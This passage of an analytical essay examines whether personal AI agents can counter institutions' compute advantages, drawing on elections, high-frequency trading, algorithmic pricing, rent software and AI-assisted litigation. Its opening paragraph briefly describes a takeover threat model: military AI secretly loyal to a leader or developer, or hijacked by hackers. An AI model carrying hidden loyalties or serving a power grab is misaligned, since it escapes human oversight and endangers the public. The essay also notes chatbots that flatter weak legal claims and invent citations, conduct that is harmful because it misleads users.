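The extreme case is a coup. *Extreme power concentration*, from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how a leader could train military AI systems to obey him personally, or how a developer could hide loyalties to itself in the models it sells to the army. Hackers might also take over the systems. A few battalions have sometimes seized power by persuading other forces not to intervene. These scenarios depend on whose orders the army's machines follow, and a plotter could succeed with far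 less compute than a large cloud company owns.

### Reinvesting the profits

A company can spend its AI profits on more compute and earn still more. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, explains why this cycle has usually corrected itself. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as the rich accumulate equipment, each new piece earns less and workers' wages rise. If AI and robots could do all the work, extra equipment would no longer need extra workers, and this correction would stop.

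Trammell and Patel measure income inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has all of it. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, and the highest on record for any country is 0.63. After full automation, they expect about 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same returns. In practice the rich save more and can buy into private companies that small investors can't, so the gap would keep growing.

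If a company earned 1 percent of world output and its income grew 30 percent a year relative to everyone else's combined, it would earn half the world's income after about 17 years. At 10 percent a year, it would take 48. No company today earns as much as 1 percent, according to 80,000 Hours. Rivals, customers and governments would have to let this growth continue the whole time, and the company would have to keep finding profitable work for its new chips. If extra instances added as little as they do on some of the tasks described earlier, buying more chips would bring in little extra income.

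### Influencing the people who make the rules

Institutions can also spend money to get rules that protect their wealth. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which used its profits for decades to shape government policy and public attitudes. 80,000 Hours suggests that a lobbyist with enough compute could prepare a separate campaign for every member of Congress, including help with that member's re-election. It adds that nobody knows how well this would work, since people may already be fairly good at resisting persuasion.

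### Which checks survive if nobody needs human labour?

Competition protects workers as it protects tenants, but only while employers need workers. Tenants stay protected for longer, provided they have money. About 60 percent of American output goes to workers as pay, a share that Kulveit and colleagues say has hardly changed in a century. If that share fell towards zero, people would need income from investments or the government to remain customers worth competing for.

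Rivalry also makes it harder for one institution to take over, since most people with power stand to lose if someone else takes over. But it pushes every company and army to replace people with AI before its rivals do. A dozen institutions could end up sharing power fairly evenly without any of them depending on the public.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak stresses law as a check on power in *All Watched Over*. Barak accepts that more computation brings more intelligence, and worries that power could become concentrated by default. But legislators and institutions can still choose how to divide it, and Barak credits America's survival to its checks and balances rather than to the quality of its presidents. Courts can now restrain the government because officials generally obey their rulings. If AI instances did the officials' work, rulings would bind the government only if developers had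 built the instances to obey courts and outsiders could inspect them to confirm it.

Compute is also useless without things it can't supply. A landlord's instances can't mend a boiler, and a data centre needs electricity, land and permission to build. Robots might eventually mend the boiler, but they can't grant planning permission. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and backed restrictions or bans in all but one (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Four Ohio communities banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, about a fiftieth of what Colossus 2's computing hardware uses.

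This check doesn't depend on labour, because residents without jobs can also vote against a data centre. But the owner can build somewhere else, and Ohio's more than 200 existing data centres keep running.

Taxes have the same weakness. Trammell and Patel think full automation would make redistribution easier as long as democracy lasts, partly because governments would no longer need to let people keep high incomes to encourage them to work. But capital would move more easily. If an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one raises its tax, the investor can put all new investment in the other. At a 5 percent return, the low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax country after about a decade. At a 100 percent return, that would take a year at most. An effective tax would therefore need many countries to cooperate, including those that gain most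 from staying out.

Could a majority still pass such a tax? *How to Count AIs* expects people to keep the vote and the power to regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue, in effect, that using the state to fix the economy makes people more dependent on the state. If most people lived on government payments funded by taxes on AI, the government would have power over them, and they could no longer put pressure on it by withholding their taxes or work.

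Their main historical evidence is the "rentier state", a government that lives on income such as oil revenue and needs little from its citizens. Saudi Arabia, for example, gives its citizens generous benefits but no chance to vote the government out. Norway is a counterexample, since it was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners are another, since most have stopped working and politicians still seek their votes. But pensioners live in countries where other people work, including the soldiers and officials who make sure that elections count. Their influence is therefore only partial evidence about a world where nobody works.

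Norway's history suggests that timing matters. *Position* (2026) argues that governments should tax AI by the token before they lose their reasons to care about citizens. Trammell and Patel consider another source of power, the ability to cause destruction, which people may still have even when nobody needs them for production. That would be a dangerous basis for democracy, and a government could use its own compute to take the ability away.

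### The two hypotheses in an election

Two extreme hypotheses are that power is proportional to the number of people with agents and that it is proportional to compute. We can test these roughly with elections, using campaign money as a proxy for the compute it can buy. If only the number of people matters, spending should not affect the result, whereas if only resources matter, a side with ten times its opponent's money should get about 91 percent of the vote.

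In November 2026, Californians rejected Proposition 40, a one-time 5 percent tax on billionaires, by 52.8 to 47.2 percent. Billionaires spent $378 million against it, and opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one (Hwang 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*). If voters would have split evenly without the campaigns, the contest exponent was at most about 0.05. If 55 percent would have supported the tax, it was about 0.14.

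Spending can be worthwhile even when the exponent is this low, because the side with 52.8 percent gets everything it wanted. The union behind the measure expected it to raise $100 billion, so lowering its chance of passing by one percentage point was worth $1 billion to the people who would have paid, well over twice what they spent.

Money may not be the only reason the tax failed. The state's Democratic governor and its teachers' association also opposed it. The same voters approved a tax on high incomes, according to LAist's *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures* (2026), so they were willing to tax the rich in some form. But the billionaires also put their own measure on the ballot, Proposition 42, which passed and will make future wealth taxes harder to enact, as *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang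 and Kuang, 2026) explains. This fits the fifth premise better, since one victory made the next one easier.

Heavy spending was less successful in that month's elections for Congress. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side backed by the two industries' super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on campaigns, lost nine of the first twelve competitive races with a result. Much of that money came from crypto, but the AI groups also spent $4.8 million on a Senate candidate in South Carolina, their largest sum in a competitive general election race, and that candidate lost. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alex Bores lost an earlier primary in New York, where one AI network spent about $15 million supporting him and a rival network spent $8.1 million against him.

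These figures leave out what the candidates and other groups spent, and super PACs may put the most money into races they are already losing. Super PACs also buy influence by spending on races that aren't close. Fairshake, the main crypto super PAC, backed 74 favourites, and all of them won. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, sees this spending as a way to reward loyalty and look unbeatable, which makes members of Congress afraid to cross the industry.

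Counting people fits these results much better than weighing resources. But most campaign money still buys advertising, and the exponent might be higher for a campaign that used its compute to hold millions of separate conversations.

### In a market with many sellers

Suppose a kettle costs $20 to make and deliver, and a buyer would pay up to $50. The only seller has a thousand times the buyer's compute. With an exponent of 0.2, the rough figure from the opponent-simulation experiment, the seller gets 80 percent of the $30 surplus and charges $44. If compute alone decided the price, the seller would charge almost $50.

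If ten sellers each have that advantage and undercut one another, the price falls to a little over $20, just as a rival landlord's offer protects a tenant with a weak agent. So the compute hypothesis fails badly on prices, at least while the sellers really compete.

The other hypothesis holds up better for prices, but not for what companies choose to make. Companies make what people spend money on, so a thousand people with excellent agents and no money won't persuade anyone to make kettles for them.

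### Where there is only one employer or agency

When 500 workers with AI agents bargain with the only large employer in their town, the workers should win if power depends on headcount, and the company should win if it depends on compute. Today the workers' strength comes mainly from being able to stop work. If a strike costs the company $100,000 a day, it has a strong reason to settle, even if its agents are much better negotiators. Once AI does 90 percent of the work, the same strike might cost $10,000 a day. Compute then explains the result better than the number of workers does, but mostly because AI has replaced their labour, and better agents wouldn't restore the bargaining power that labour gave them.

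A benefits office is different because its power comes from its legal right to decide. It could have less compute than its claimants combined and still refuse to pay any one of them. A good agent can make sure a claim is complete and correct, but that may not be enough if the office uses its instances to look for reasons to refuse.

Voters can order the office to stop if enough of them care. But if it wrongly refuses 5,000 people in a country with 10 million voters, those people are only 0.05 percent of the electorate, so they would probably do better in court than at the polls.

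## What trading and pricing algorithms did to individuals

For years, people who buy shares, petrol or allergy tablets have dealt with companies whose software reacts far faster than they can. Most of this software is much simpler than AI agents, but its effects show how individuals fared when institutions had a huge technical advantage. People who buy and hold shares have lost very little to faster traders. Some shoppers have paid more, mainly because the software made it less worthwhile for sellers to undercut each other.

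### How a faster machine profits from an old price

A market maker is a firm that constantly offers both to buy and to sell a share, and earns the gap between the two prices, called the spread. Suppose a market maker offers to sell a share for $100.01, and then good news makes the share worth $100.10. For a moment, the old offer, called a stale quote, is still on the exchange. The market maker's computer sends a message to cancel it, while other firms' computers send orders to buy at $100.01. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If a rival's order arrives before the cancellation, the market maker loses 9 cents a share to the rival.

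The news that trading algorithms react to is often a price change in another market. When the price of a contract on the S&P 500 share index moves in Chicago, the prices of funds that track the index should move too, and firms race to trade at the old prices before they change. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, estimated that the race in this one pair of products was worth about $75 million a year to the winners.

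Even when everybody sees the news at the same instant, the exchange has to put one message first, so somebody always gets the profit. If ten firms are equally fast and one of them is the market maker, the market maker loses the race nine times out of ten. A firm that becomes slightly faster than the others wins almost every race, so the others have to catch up or give up. Once they catch up, each firm wins a tenth of the races again, but all of them have paid for new equipment. Budish and his co-authors found that competition had raised the speed needed to capture the opportunities without making them smaller or rarer.

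Firms racing to trade first have bought microwave links, undersea cables and space on rooftops next to exchanges. Market makers cover their losses from these races by charging a wider spread, which other investors pay.

### Who wins the races and what they cost

Ordinary exchange records omit failed orders, so they don't show who lost the races between firms to trade first. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used 2.2 billion London Stock Exchange messages, including failed orders, from 43 trading days in 2015. The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner typically beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4 percent of races, random delays inside the exchange let the second message win.

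Races made up about 22 percent of trading in these shares, and six firms won 82 percent of the races. Those firms did about 80 percent of the taking in races but supplied only 42 percent of the quotes, so they mostly took stale quotes from other market participants.

The average race was worth only about £2, but Aquilina and his co-authors estimate that the races add up to about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. Spread over all trading outside the races, that is about 53 cents per $10,000 traded (0.53 basis points). Investors' total trading cost was just over $3 per $10,000, so eliminating the races would reduce it by about 17 percent. A pension fund that trades $10 billion of shares a year would save around $530,000 annually. Aquilina and his co-authors think the cost is too small for ordinary households to worry about when making retirement and savings decisions.

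Automation has also made trading much cheaper. Most of the fall in costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, as computers replaced people on trading floors. Firms began competing over millionths of a second only later, so the speed race probably contributed little to that saving.

### Holders and frequent traders

How much an individual pays depends mostly on how often they trade. Suppose two people each have $10,000 and pay the London rates, ignoring commissions and taxes. One buys shares once and keeps them, which costs about $3, including 53 cents because of the races. The other trades the full amount on each of 250 days, for a total of $2.5 million. That costs about $750 a year, including about $130 because of the races, so this person has to earn 7.5 percent a year to break even.

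Frequent traders did badly long before trading firms competed over microseconds. Brad Barber and Terrance Odean's *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (2000) studied 66,465 American households with accounts at a discount broker between 1991 and 1996. The households that traded most earned 11.4 percent a year, while the average household earned 16.4 percent and the market returned 17.9 percent. Commissions and spreads, which were much higher then, explain most of the difference. Trading less would have helped these households far more than a faster computer.

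An index fund owns shares in every company in an index and trades mainly when the index changes or people put money in or take it out. Its investors get roughly the market's return, minus a small fee, without having to outperform other traders. The fund loses some money to faster traders, but each investor's share of that loss is tiny.

### Auctions that make small speed advantages worthless

Budish and his co-authors proposed that exchanges replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second, treat them as simultaneous, and carry out every trade at the single price where supply meets demand.

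In the example above, the market maker would have until the end of the interval to cancel its $100.01 offer. If it failed to, nine firms would have to outbid one another for the shares, because being first wouldn't help them. Their bids would push the price towards $100.10 and leave the market maker with almost no loss. A firm that is 5 microseconds faster than its rivals would benefit only if the news arrived in the last 5 microseconds of the interval, which happens one time in 20,000. In a continuous market, the contest exponent for speed is practically infinite because even a slightly faster firm wins. A batch auction brings the exponent close to zero without slowing anyone's computer.

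Regulators in several countries have investigated high-frequency trading without agreeing on what to do. Some exchanges have tried milder changes. In 2016 the American markets regulator, the SEC, approved the exchange IEX, which delays orders by 350 microseconds. In 2020 the SEC rejected a plan by another exchange, Cboe EDGA, to delay only the orders that would trade against existing quotes. Cboe's European business runs very short auctions alongside continuous trading. By contrast, Taiwan's stock exchange replaced its regular auctions with continuous trading in 2020.

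The exchanges have little reason to end the race. Budish has argued that they make their money from selling data and speed rather than from trading fees, according to the investment firm a16z crypto's summary of one of his talks. The winning firms also have billions of dollars a year to protect, while a household that loses 53 cents is unlikely to campaign for a new auction design.

### How a faster shop can raise prices

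Faster pricing algorithms can raise retail prices even if the sellers never cooperate. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2019) tracked the prices of allergy medicines at five large online retailers. Two could change their prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them weekly. For the same products, the daily retailer charged about 10 percent more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers about 30 percent more.

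The fastest retailer was the cheapest, but its speed may also have raised everyone's prices. Suppose two online pharmacies sell the same tablets, which cost them nothing. Each sells 300 packs a week, minus 20 for every dollar of its own price, plus 10 for every dollar of its rival's price. If they set their prices at the same moment, each does best by charging $10 and earns $2,000 a week.

Now suppose one pharmacy can change its price only on Sundays, while the other can respond within the hour. The fast pharmacy's best price is $7.50 plus a quarter of the slow one's price. The slow pharmacy knows that if it charges a dollar more, the fast one will charge 25 cents more, so it will lose fewer customers than if the fast one kept its price the same. It raises its price to $10.71, and the fast pharmacy then charges $10.18. The slow one earns $2,009 and the fast one $2,072. Both earn more because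 their customers pay more, although each pharmacy is only responding to the other in its own interest.

Brown and MacKay fitted a more detailed model to the five retailers. It implied that, compared with a market where everyone set prices simultaneously, the retailers' pricing technology raised average prices by 5 percent and profits by 10 percent, and reduced the benefit to shoppers by 4 percent. These effects are simulated because nobody could observe the same retailers without their algorithms.

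In *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, Brown and MacKay found that a firm that changes prices faster than its rival, and commits to its pricing rule for a long time, can push prices up even when the rival thinks only about immediate profit. In their model, shoppers can end up worse off than if the two firms had openly fixed prices. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022), which MacKay wrote with a legal scholar, stresses that a single firm with a better algorithm can set off these price increases. Competition law has trouble addressing this because it usually looks for an agreement between firms.

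### Programs that learn to punish price cuts

Pricing programs can also learn to collude without being told to. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), two simple programs competed in a simulated market. Each program could choose among 15 prices and remembered the last price that each side had charged. It kept a 3,375-entry table of how profitable each price had been in each situation. It usually picked the price that looked best, but at first it often tried random ones.

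The researchers measured the result as

Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

where π is the average profit the programs earned, πᴺ is the profit under ordinary competition, and πᴹ is the profit if both firms acted as one monopoly. The programs reached between 70 and 90 percent, depending on how they learned. If competition would have earned each firm $100 and monopoly $200, they earned $170 to $190.

The pricing programs kept prices high by punishing price cuts. When one program lowered its price, the other lowered its own for a while, and then both gradually returned to the higher price. Programs with no memory couldn't do this, and their profits stayed close to the competitive level. With three or four sellers, the programs colluded less, but their profits were still well above the competitive level.

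A typical pair of pricing programs took about 850,000 rounds to settle, which would be 97 years if a shop changed its price every hour. But prices began rising much earlier, and a shop could train its program in a simulation first. The programs also needed almost no compute by modern standards. A table of 3,375 numbers would fit on any phone, so a shop doesn't need a data centre to keep prices high this way.

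### German petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for the same effect at German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its prices and how quickly it responded to competitors, oil prices and the weather. They counted a station as a user if at least two of these four measures changed within four weeks. About a fifth of stations met the test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

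Stations that buy software may differ from those that don't, so the researchers used how widely each brand had adopted it to isolate the software's effect. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, wrote in a shorter article of the same name that the software raised margins by about 15 percent. Stations without a local competitor saw no increase. In places with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station used the software, and then by almost 40 percent. An earlier working paper by Assad and the same co-authors put the average increase at 9 percent and the increase in two-station markets at 28 percent, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

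If a station's margin was 8 cents a litre, raising it by 40 percent would add €1.60 to the price of 50 litres. The stations also behaved like Calvano's programs. Once all the stations used the software, they were more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. That looks like collusion, although Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence that any company broke the law.

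Drivers did worst where all the stations had the software, so the harm didn't come from one station having much better technology than another. It also didn't come from drivers being badly informed, because German law makes stations report their prices to a public database that supplies drivers' comparison apps. But the same data lets each station's software detect a competitor's price cut almost immediately.

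### Rent-setting software

The landlord's chatbot in the earlier examples negotiates with individual tenants, while software sold by RealPage, a Texas company, recommends what rent landlords should ask. In late 2022 and early 2023, renters sued RealPage and about 50 of the largest American apartment owners and managers, alleging that the software had helped landlords collude to raise rents. Clark and Ershov describe this kind of arrangement as a wheel, with the software at the hub passing information between landlords who never speak to one another.

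In October 2026, a federal court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million over RealPage's rent-pricing software (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). They cover people who rented a flat in a building licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025, according to the official settlement website (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*). The companies agreed to change their business practices. They deny wrongdoing, and the court didn't decide whether they had broken the law, so the settlements don't prove that the software raised rents.

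If five million renters shared the money equally, each would get $72 before legal fees. An extra $20 a month in rent costs a tenant $240 a year.

Governments have acted too. Law360's *Willow Bridge Reaches DOJ Deal To End Price-Fixing Claims* reports that another large property manager settled a separate government lawsuit in North Carolina. In October 2025, New York State banned rent-setting software that coordinates between landlords. The next month, the Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage that would stop the company from training its software on landlords' private data less than a year old.

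Software like this could take away much of the benefit a tenant gets from a good agent. In the earlier example, a similar flat at $1,500 a month, including the expense of moving, reduced the rent from $1,640 to $1,480. If shared software raised the price of the alternative to $1,700, the most the tenant would pay to stay, the rent would remain at $1,640. The tenant's agent could search every vacant flat in the city without finding a useful rival offer.

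### Prices based on personal data

A seller can also use what it knows about individual shoppers to charge them different prices for the same thing, which critics call surveillance pricing. The New York City Council cited a whistleblower from a large ride-hailing company who said that its app charged people more when their phone batteries were low, because they might have no other way home. Smalley notes in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (2026) that people widely suspect grocery shops, airlines and ride-hailing companies of doing this, but that public evidence is limited. In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission ordered nine companies, including Uber, Walmart and Target, to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay.

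Personalised prices may do less harm when competing sellers make different mistakes about what a shopper will pay. If a shopper would pay $50 for a pair of shoes, and one shop guesses $50 while another guesses $35, the shopper can buy them for $35. If both shops use the same prediction model, both may guess $50 and charge that. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) finds that shoppers do worse as firms' predictions become more alike, even if the firms never communicate. It also finds that firms have more reason to give up accuracy for coordination as shoppers become more sensitive to price.

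Since November 2025, New York State has required businesses to tell shoppers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. The notice doesn't show whether the price is higher than other people's. In July 2026, New Jersey went further and banned the practice for groceries, including prices based on data from cameras and sensors in shops, according to MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026). The state also paused new electronic shelf labels for a year, according to PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026). Maryland, Connecticut and Seattle have bans as well.

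New York City's council voted 44 to 5 for its own ban on 12 November, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation. According to EPIC's *New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing*, the bill targets algorithms that use personal data to offer customers different prices for the same good or service, but allows genuine discounts and loyalty schemes. A similar statewide bill passed in June and was still waiting for the governor's signature in mid-November.

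### Have shoppers' own tools lowered prices?

Price-comparison websites, an early kind of shopping assistant, did lower prices in at least one market. The economists Jeffrey Brown and Austan Goolsbee found in 2002 that the sites had reduced US term life insurance prices by 8 to 15 percent. These policies are fairly standard but had been hard to compare, so listing their prices on a website made a large difference.

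When Brown and MacKay did their study, anyone could have compared five retailers' allergy tablet prices in a few minutes, yet large differences remained. An agent that compared prices for every purchase would save about 23 percent for people who normally buy from the retailers that update prices weekly. It could also detect some personalised prices. Smalley describes how a reporter at a San Francisco news outlet changed a browser's location and found that people in Phoenix and the Midwest paid less for the same New York hotel rooms. An agent could run that check for a few cents, unless the seller blocked it.

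It is still unclear whether AI shopping agents have lowered prices for everyone in any market. If every shopper had one, a shop that cut its price would win customers faster, which should encourage price cuts. But rivals' software may respond before the shop has gained much. Suppose a $1 cut attracts 10 extra customers an hour without agents and 100 with them. The cut would win 1,680 customers without agents if rivals took a week to respond, but fewer than two with agents if rivals responded within a minute, so the shop may decide against it.

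### How far these markets resemble a world of AI agents

In both markets, institutions could make a lot of money from amounts too small for one person to fight over. Similarly, a landlord that gains $20 a month from each of 20,000 tenants would make $400,000 a month, while each tenant would lose too little to fight over alone. Renters in the RealPage case got money back because a class action combined their claims, and shoppers got laws against surveillance pricing because councils and legislatures acted for all of them.

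An institution's advantage in speed or compute was a poor guide to how much individuals lost. Trading firms are many thousands of times faster than any human investor, yet they take only 53 cents from a $10,000 trade. Petrol stations using ordinary commercial software raised their margins by up to 40 percent when none of them had better technology than its competitors. The harm depended more on whether sellers still had a reason to undercut each other.

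The comparison with trading is probably too optimistic for many other disputes. An investor can hold an index fund and ignore the race for speed, but a tenant has to live somewhere and a taxpayer can't ignore the tax office. Speed is also a narrow advantage, which an exchange can remove by giving equal treatment to all orders that arrive within the same tenth of a second, whereas a court can't remove a landlord's advantage in legal reasoning that way. Pricing software only sets prices, while an AI agent could also draft the lease, argue with the tenant and lobby against rent control.

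The comparison with pricing may be too pessimistic, because drivers' apps could only show them prices, while personal agents could also organise buyers. Suppose the agents of 1,000 drivers promised all of next month's petrol purchases to whichever local station made the lowest sealed bid. The winning station would get all of those customers, and its rivals' software couldn't match its price in time because the bids would stay secret until the contest ended.

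## AI help in legal disputes with richer opponents

In 1974 the law professor Marc Galanter asked why richer parties tend to do better in court even when the judges are fair and the rules are the same for everyone. His essay, *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, attributes much of their advantage to how often each side goes to court.

### Repeat players and one-shotters

Galanter used the term "one-shotters" for people who rarely go to court, such as a tenant fighting an eviction, and "repeat players" for those who fight many similar cases over the years, such as insurers and large landlords. The two groups only roughly match the poor and the rich, since a poor defendant who is often charged with shoplifting is also a repeat player.

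The table lists the main advantages Galanter saw in being a repeat player, and how far a personal agent could make up for them.

| Repeat player's advantage | Could a personal agent supply it? |
|---|---|
| Knowing the law and the usual arguments | Mostly |
| Drafting documents cheaply | Yes |
| Preparing before a dispute begins | Partly: it can keep records, but the landlord still writes the lease |
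| Knowing the court's staff and their habits | Very little |
| A reputation for carrying out threats | Not for one person alone |
| Accepting some losses to gain over many cases | No |
| Choosing which cases to settle and which to fight | No |
| Lobbying for better rules | Not for one person alone |

Suppose a tenant has an even chance of winning $10,000, and the landlord offers $3,000 to settle. An AI agent can tell the tenant that the offer is too low because the claim is worth $5,000 on average, but a tenant who can't afford to end up with nothing may still accept. The landlord can more easily risk losing because it has a thousand such disputes, so its wins and losses will roughly even out.

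Now suppose the landlord expects to lose, and a ruling would help thousands of its other tenants. The landlord can offer this tenant the full $10,000. A loyal agent should recommend taking the money. If the tenant accepts, the court never makes the ruling, and the landlord can keep a rule that hurts the others.

According to Advicenow's *Why the "haves" come out ahead*, Galanter also asks whether the "have-nots" could change this by acting together. A tenants' union can turn down a settlement to get a ruling and reuse its preparation across many cases, as the landlord does. But success in court may matter less than Galanter's essay suggests. *A Classic at 25* argues that winning in court has little to do with why the "haves" do so well in life generally. A landlord, for example, keeps the advantage of owning the building even after losing every lawsuit.

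### More people are suing without lawyers

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) studied about 2.8 million civil cases in American federal courts. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, 11.3 percent of plaintiffs represented themselves. Afterwards the share averaged 16.9 percent, and it reached 22.3 percent in the last quarter of the 2025 fiscal year. The number of cases with lawyers fell only slightly, so most of the increase probably didn't come from plaintiffs dropping their lawyers.

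Cohen-Sasson then flagged complaints that read as if AI had written them, with even sentence lengths, typical AI vocabulary and a wide range of words. Among complaints that didn't use a court form, the flagged ones contained 37 percent more legal citations per thousand words than the others. But courts dismissed 61.1 percent of the flagged cases and 53.6 percent of the others. Among cases that reached a clear judgment, plaintiffs won 6.4 percent of the flagged ones and 8.4 percent of the others. The difference in win rates could easily be chance, because only 47 flagged cases reached a clear judgment.

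These figures don't show that AI made anyone's case worse. AI may have helped people file weak claims they would otherwise have given up on, and a chatbot that agrees with its user can make a weak claim look strong. Many recent cases were also still open, so the results overrepresent cases that ended quickly.

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) compared self-represented cases from before and after AI tools spread. Among cases that ended within 180 days, the share that settled rose from about 20 to 23 percent. Judgments against the self-represented side fell from 19 to 13 percent. But dismissals, which are usually a defeat for the person who sued, rose from 60 to 63 percent, and clear wins for the self-represented side stayed below 1 percent.

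The number of these settlements more than doubled, from about 390 to over 900 a quarter. If most of the new plaintiffs would never have sued without AI, hundreds more people a quarter got a settlement than would have without it, even though each plaintiff's chance of settling barely changed. The study doesn't report how much money they received.

Almost all of the growth came from people who sued. The number of federal cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer fell from 4,650 a year to 3,896.

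Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points out that self-represented filings began rising in 2021, before ChatGPT, and that growing household debt and weaker federal enforcement could also have pushed people into court. Shah and Levy accept that they haven't shown AI caused the increase.

AI detectors are also unreliable on legal writing. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that one detector flagged between 10 and 98 percent of the same complaints, depending on its settings. The Stanford researchers calibrated their method on filings with known AI errors, then found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints they examined from Santa Clara County, California. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* notes that this figure excludes debt collection cases, which companies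 usually file.

### Invented cases and unchecked advice

In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Other lawyers and prosecutors have since submitted filings with fake citations, and AI errors have appeared in a judge's ruling. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of cases in which judges have criticised someone for citing fictitious sources. It leaves out fakes that nobody caught, so it can't be used to measure how common the problem is.

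*An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom* describes how American judges are responding to AI in court. Many rely on an existing rule that anyone who signs a filing must first make reasonable checks, and some order everyone in their courtroom to disclose any use of AI. An agent can prevent invented citations fairly easily by looking up each case, but it is harder to notice that a real case doesn't support the argument.

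Many people who use AI in their own legal disputes may not check its advice. Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) analysed 153 Reddit posts by such people in *Credible, Not Always Correct*. Only 17.3 percent mentioned checking the advice against another model, a legal source or a professional, though others may have checked without saying so.

In one of these posts, a landlord waived a fee minutes after the tenant sent a formal letter citing the law. Letters like this may become less effective. A lawyer's letter used to show that the tenant had already spent money and might sue, but now any tenant can use AI to write a similar letter for pennies.

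### What the experiments measured

*AI and jobs* (2025) summarises a trial by Schwarcz and colleagues in which 127 law students did six realistic legal tasks. Those who used o1-preview, a long outdated OpenAI model, worked 12 to 28 percent faster and did better work on most tasks. The model also narrowed the gap in quality between stronger and weaker students.

People without legal training may leave out facts that an agent needs. In a small experiment in *LexPilot* (2026), eight law students and eight other students read about real Chinese cases for two minutes each, then wrote to a legal assistant from memory. The law students included 86.6 percent of the key details and the others 68.1 percent. A good agent could recover some of the missing details by asking questions.

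For *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), Cheong, Liu and colleagues interviewed 17 people who work in public defence in the United States. The interviewees thought AI would help most with reviewing large amounts of digital evidence, and least with strategy and speaking in court. Evidence review is also where a richer opponent can most easily overwhelm a small office.

None of this research measured whether AI changed the result of a real dispute. A better test would offer AI agents to a random half of the people sued for debt in one county, then compare the two halves on how many people responded to the lawsuit, how much they had to pay, and how the companies suing them reacted.

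### Why cheaper legal work may not mean cheaper justice

Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* that clients want outcomes, such as a favourable settlement, and that briefs and motions are only a means to them. If both sides can produce ten times as many briefs, neither is closer to winning. They may end up in an arms race, doing more work to reach the same result.

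The main historical example Curl and his co-authors give is discovery, the stage at which each side must give the other relevant documents. Computers made searching documents cheaper, but they also created far more documents to search. Lawyers could request too many documents or bury an opponent in irrelevant ones. Average litigation costs at America's 200 largest companies rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008, counting only cases with over $250,000 in legal fees. They accept that this doesn't prove that digitisation caused the increase.

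The contest formula used earlier leads to the same conclusion. When both sides have the same stake and pay the same price for legal work, each side's best budget is the contest exponent times the amount at stake, divided by four, whatever that price is. In the earlier $600 rent dispute, with an exponent of 1, that budget was $150. At $100 an hour, it buys an hour and a half of legal work. If AI cuts the price to $1 an hour, each side still spends $150 but gets 150 hours' worth of work, and the odds stay even.

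Shah and Levy found some evidence of this. In the first 180 days, self-represented cases generated 38 percent more docket entries (filings, orders and other recorded steps) than before AI, and cases with lawyers generated 23 percent more. Cases didn't end sooner. These are separate groups of cases, though, so the figures don't show that opponents were responding to each other.

The argument is weaker when one side couldn't afford to take part before. A tenant who would once have given up a $600 dispute because a lawyer cost $2,000 can now at least reply. Cheap filings can even favour individuals. Davis Wright Tremaine's *AI Generated Claims Become Litigation Pressure* (2026) warns that baseless AI-written claims increase defence costs and the pressure to settle. The law firm has an interest in saying so, but a company that would spend $5,000 getting a weak claim dismissed may well settle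 for $3,000. That pressure disappears if the company's own AI can answer the claim for $50.

### Disputes with a limit on effort

Small claims courts handle low-value disputes with short hearings and simple rules. In California, lawyers generally can't represent either side at a small claims hearing.

Suppose these limits mean that only the first ten hours of legal work can affect a $600 case. At $100 an hour, the limit makes no difference, because each side buys only an hour and a half. At $1 an hour, each side reaches the limit for $10. Cheaper legal work therefore cuts their combined spending from $300 to $20.

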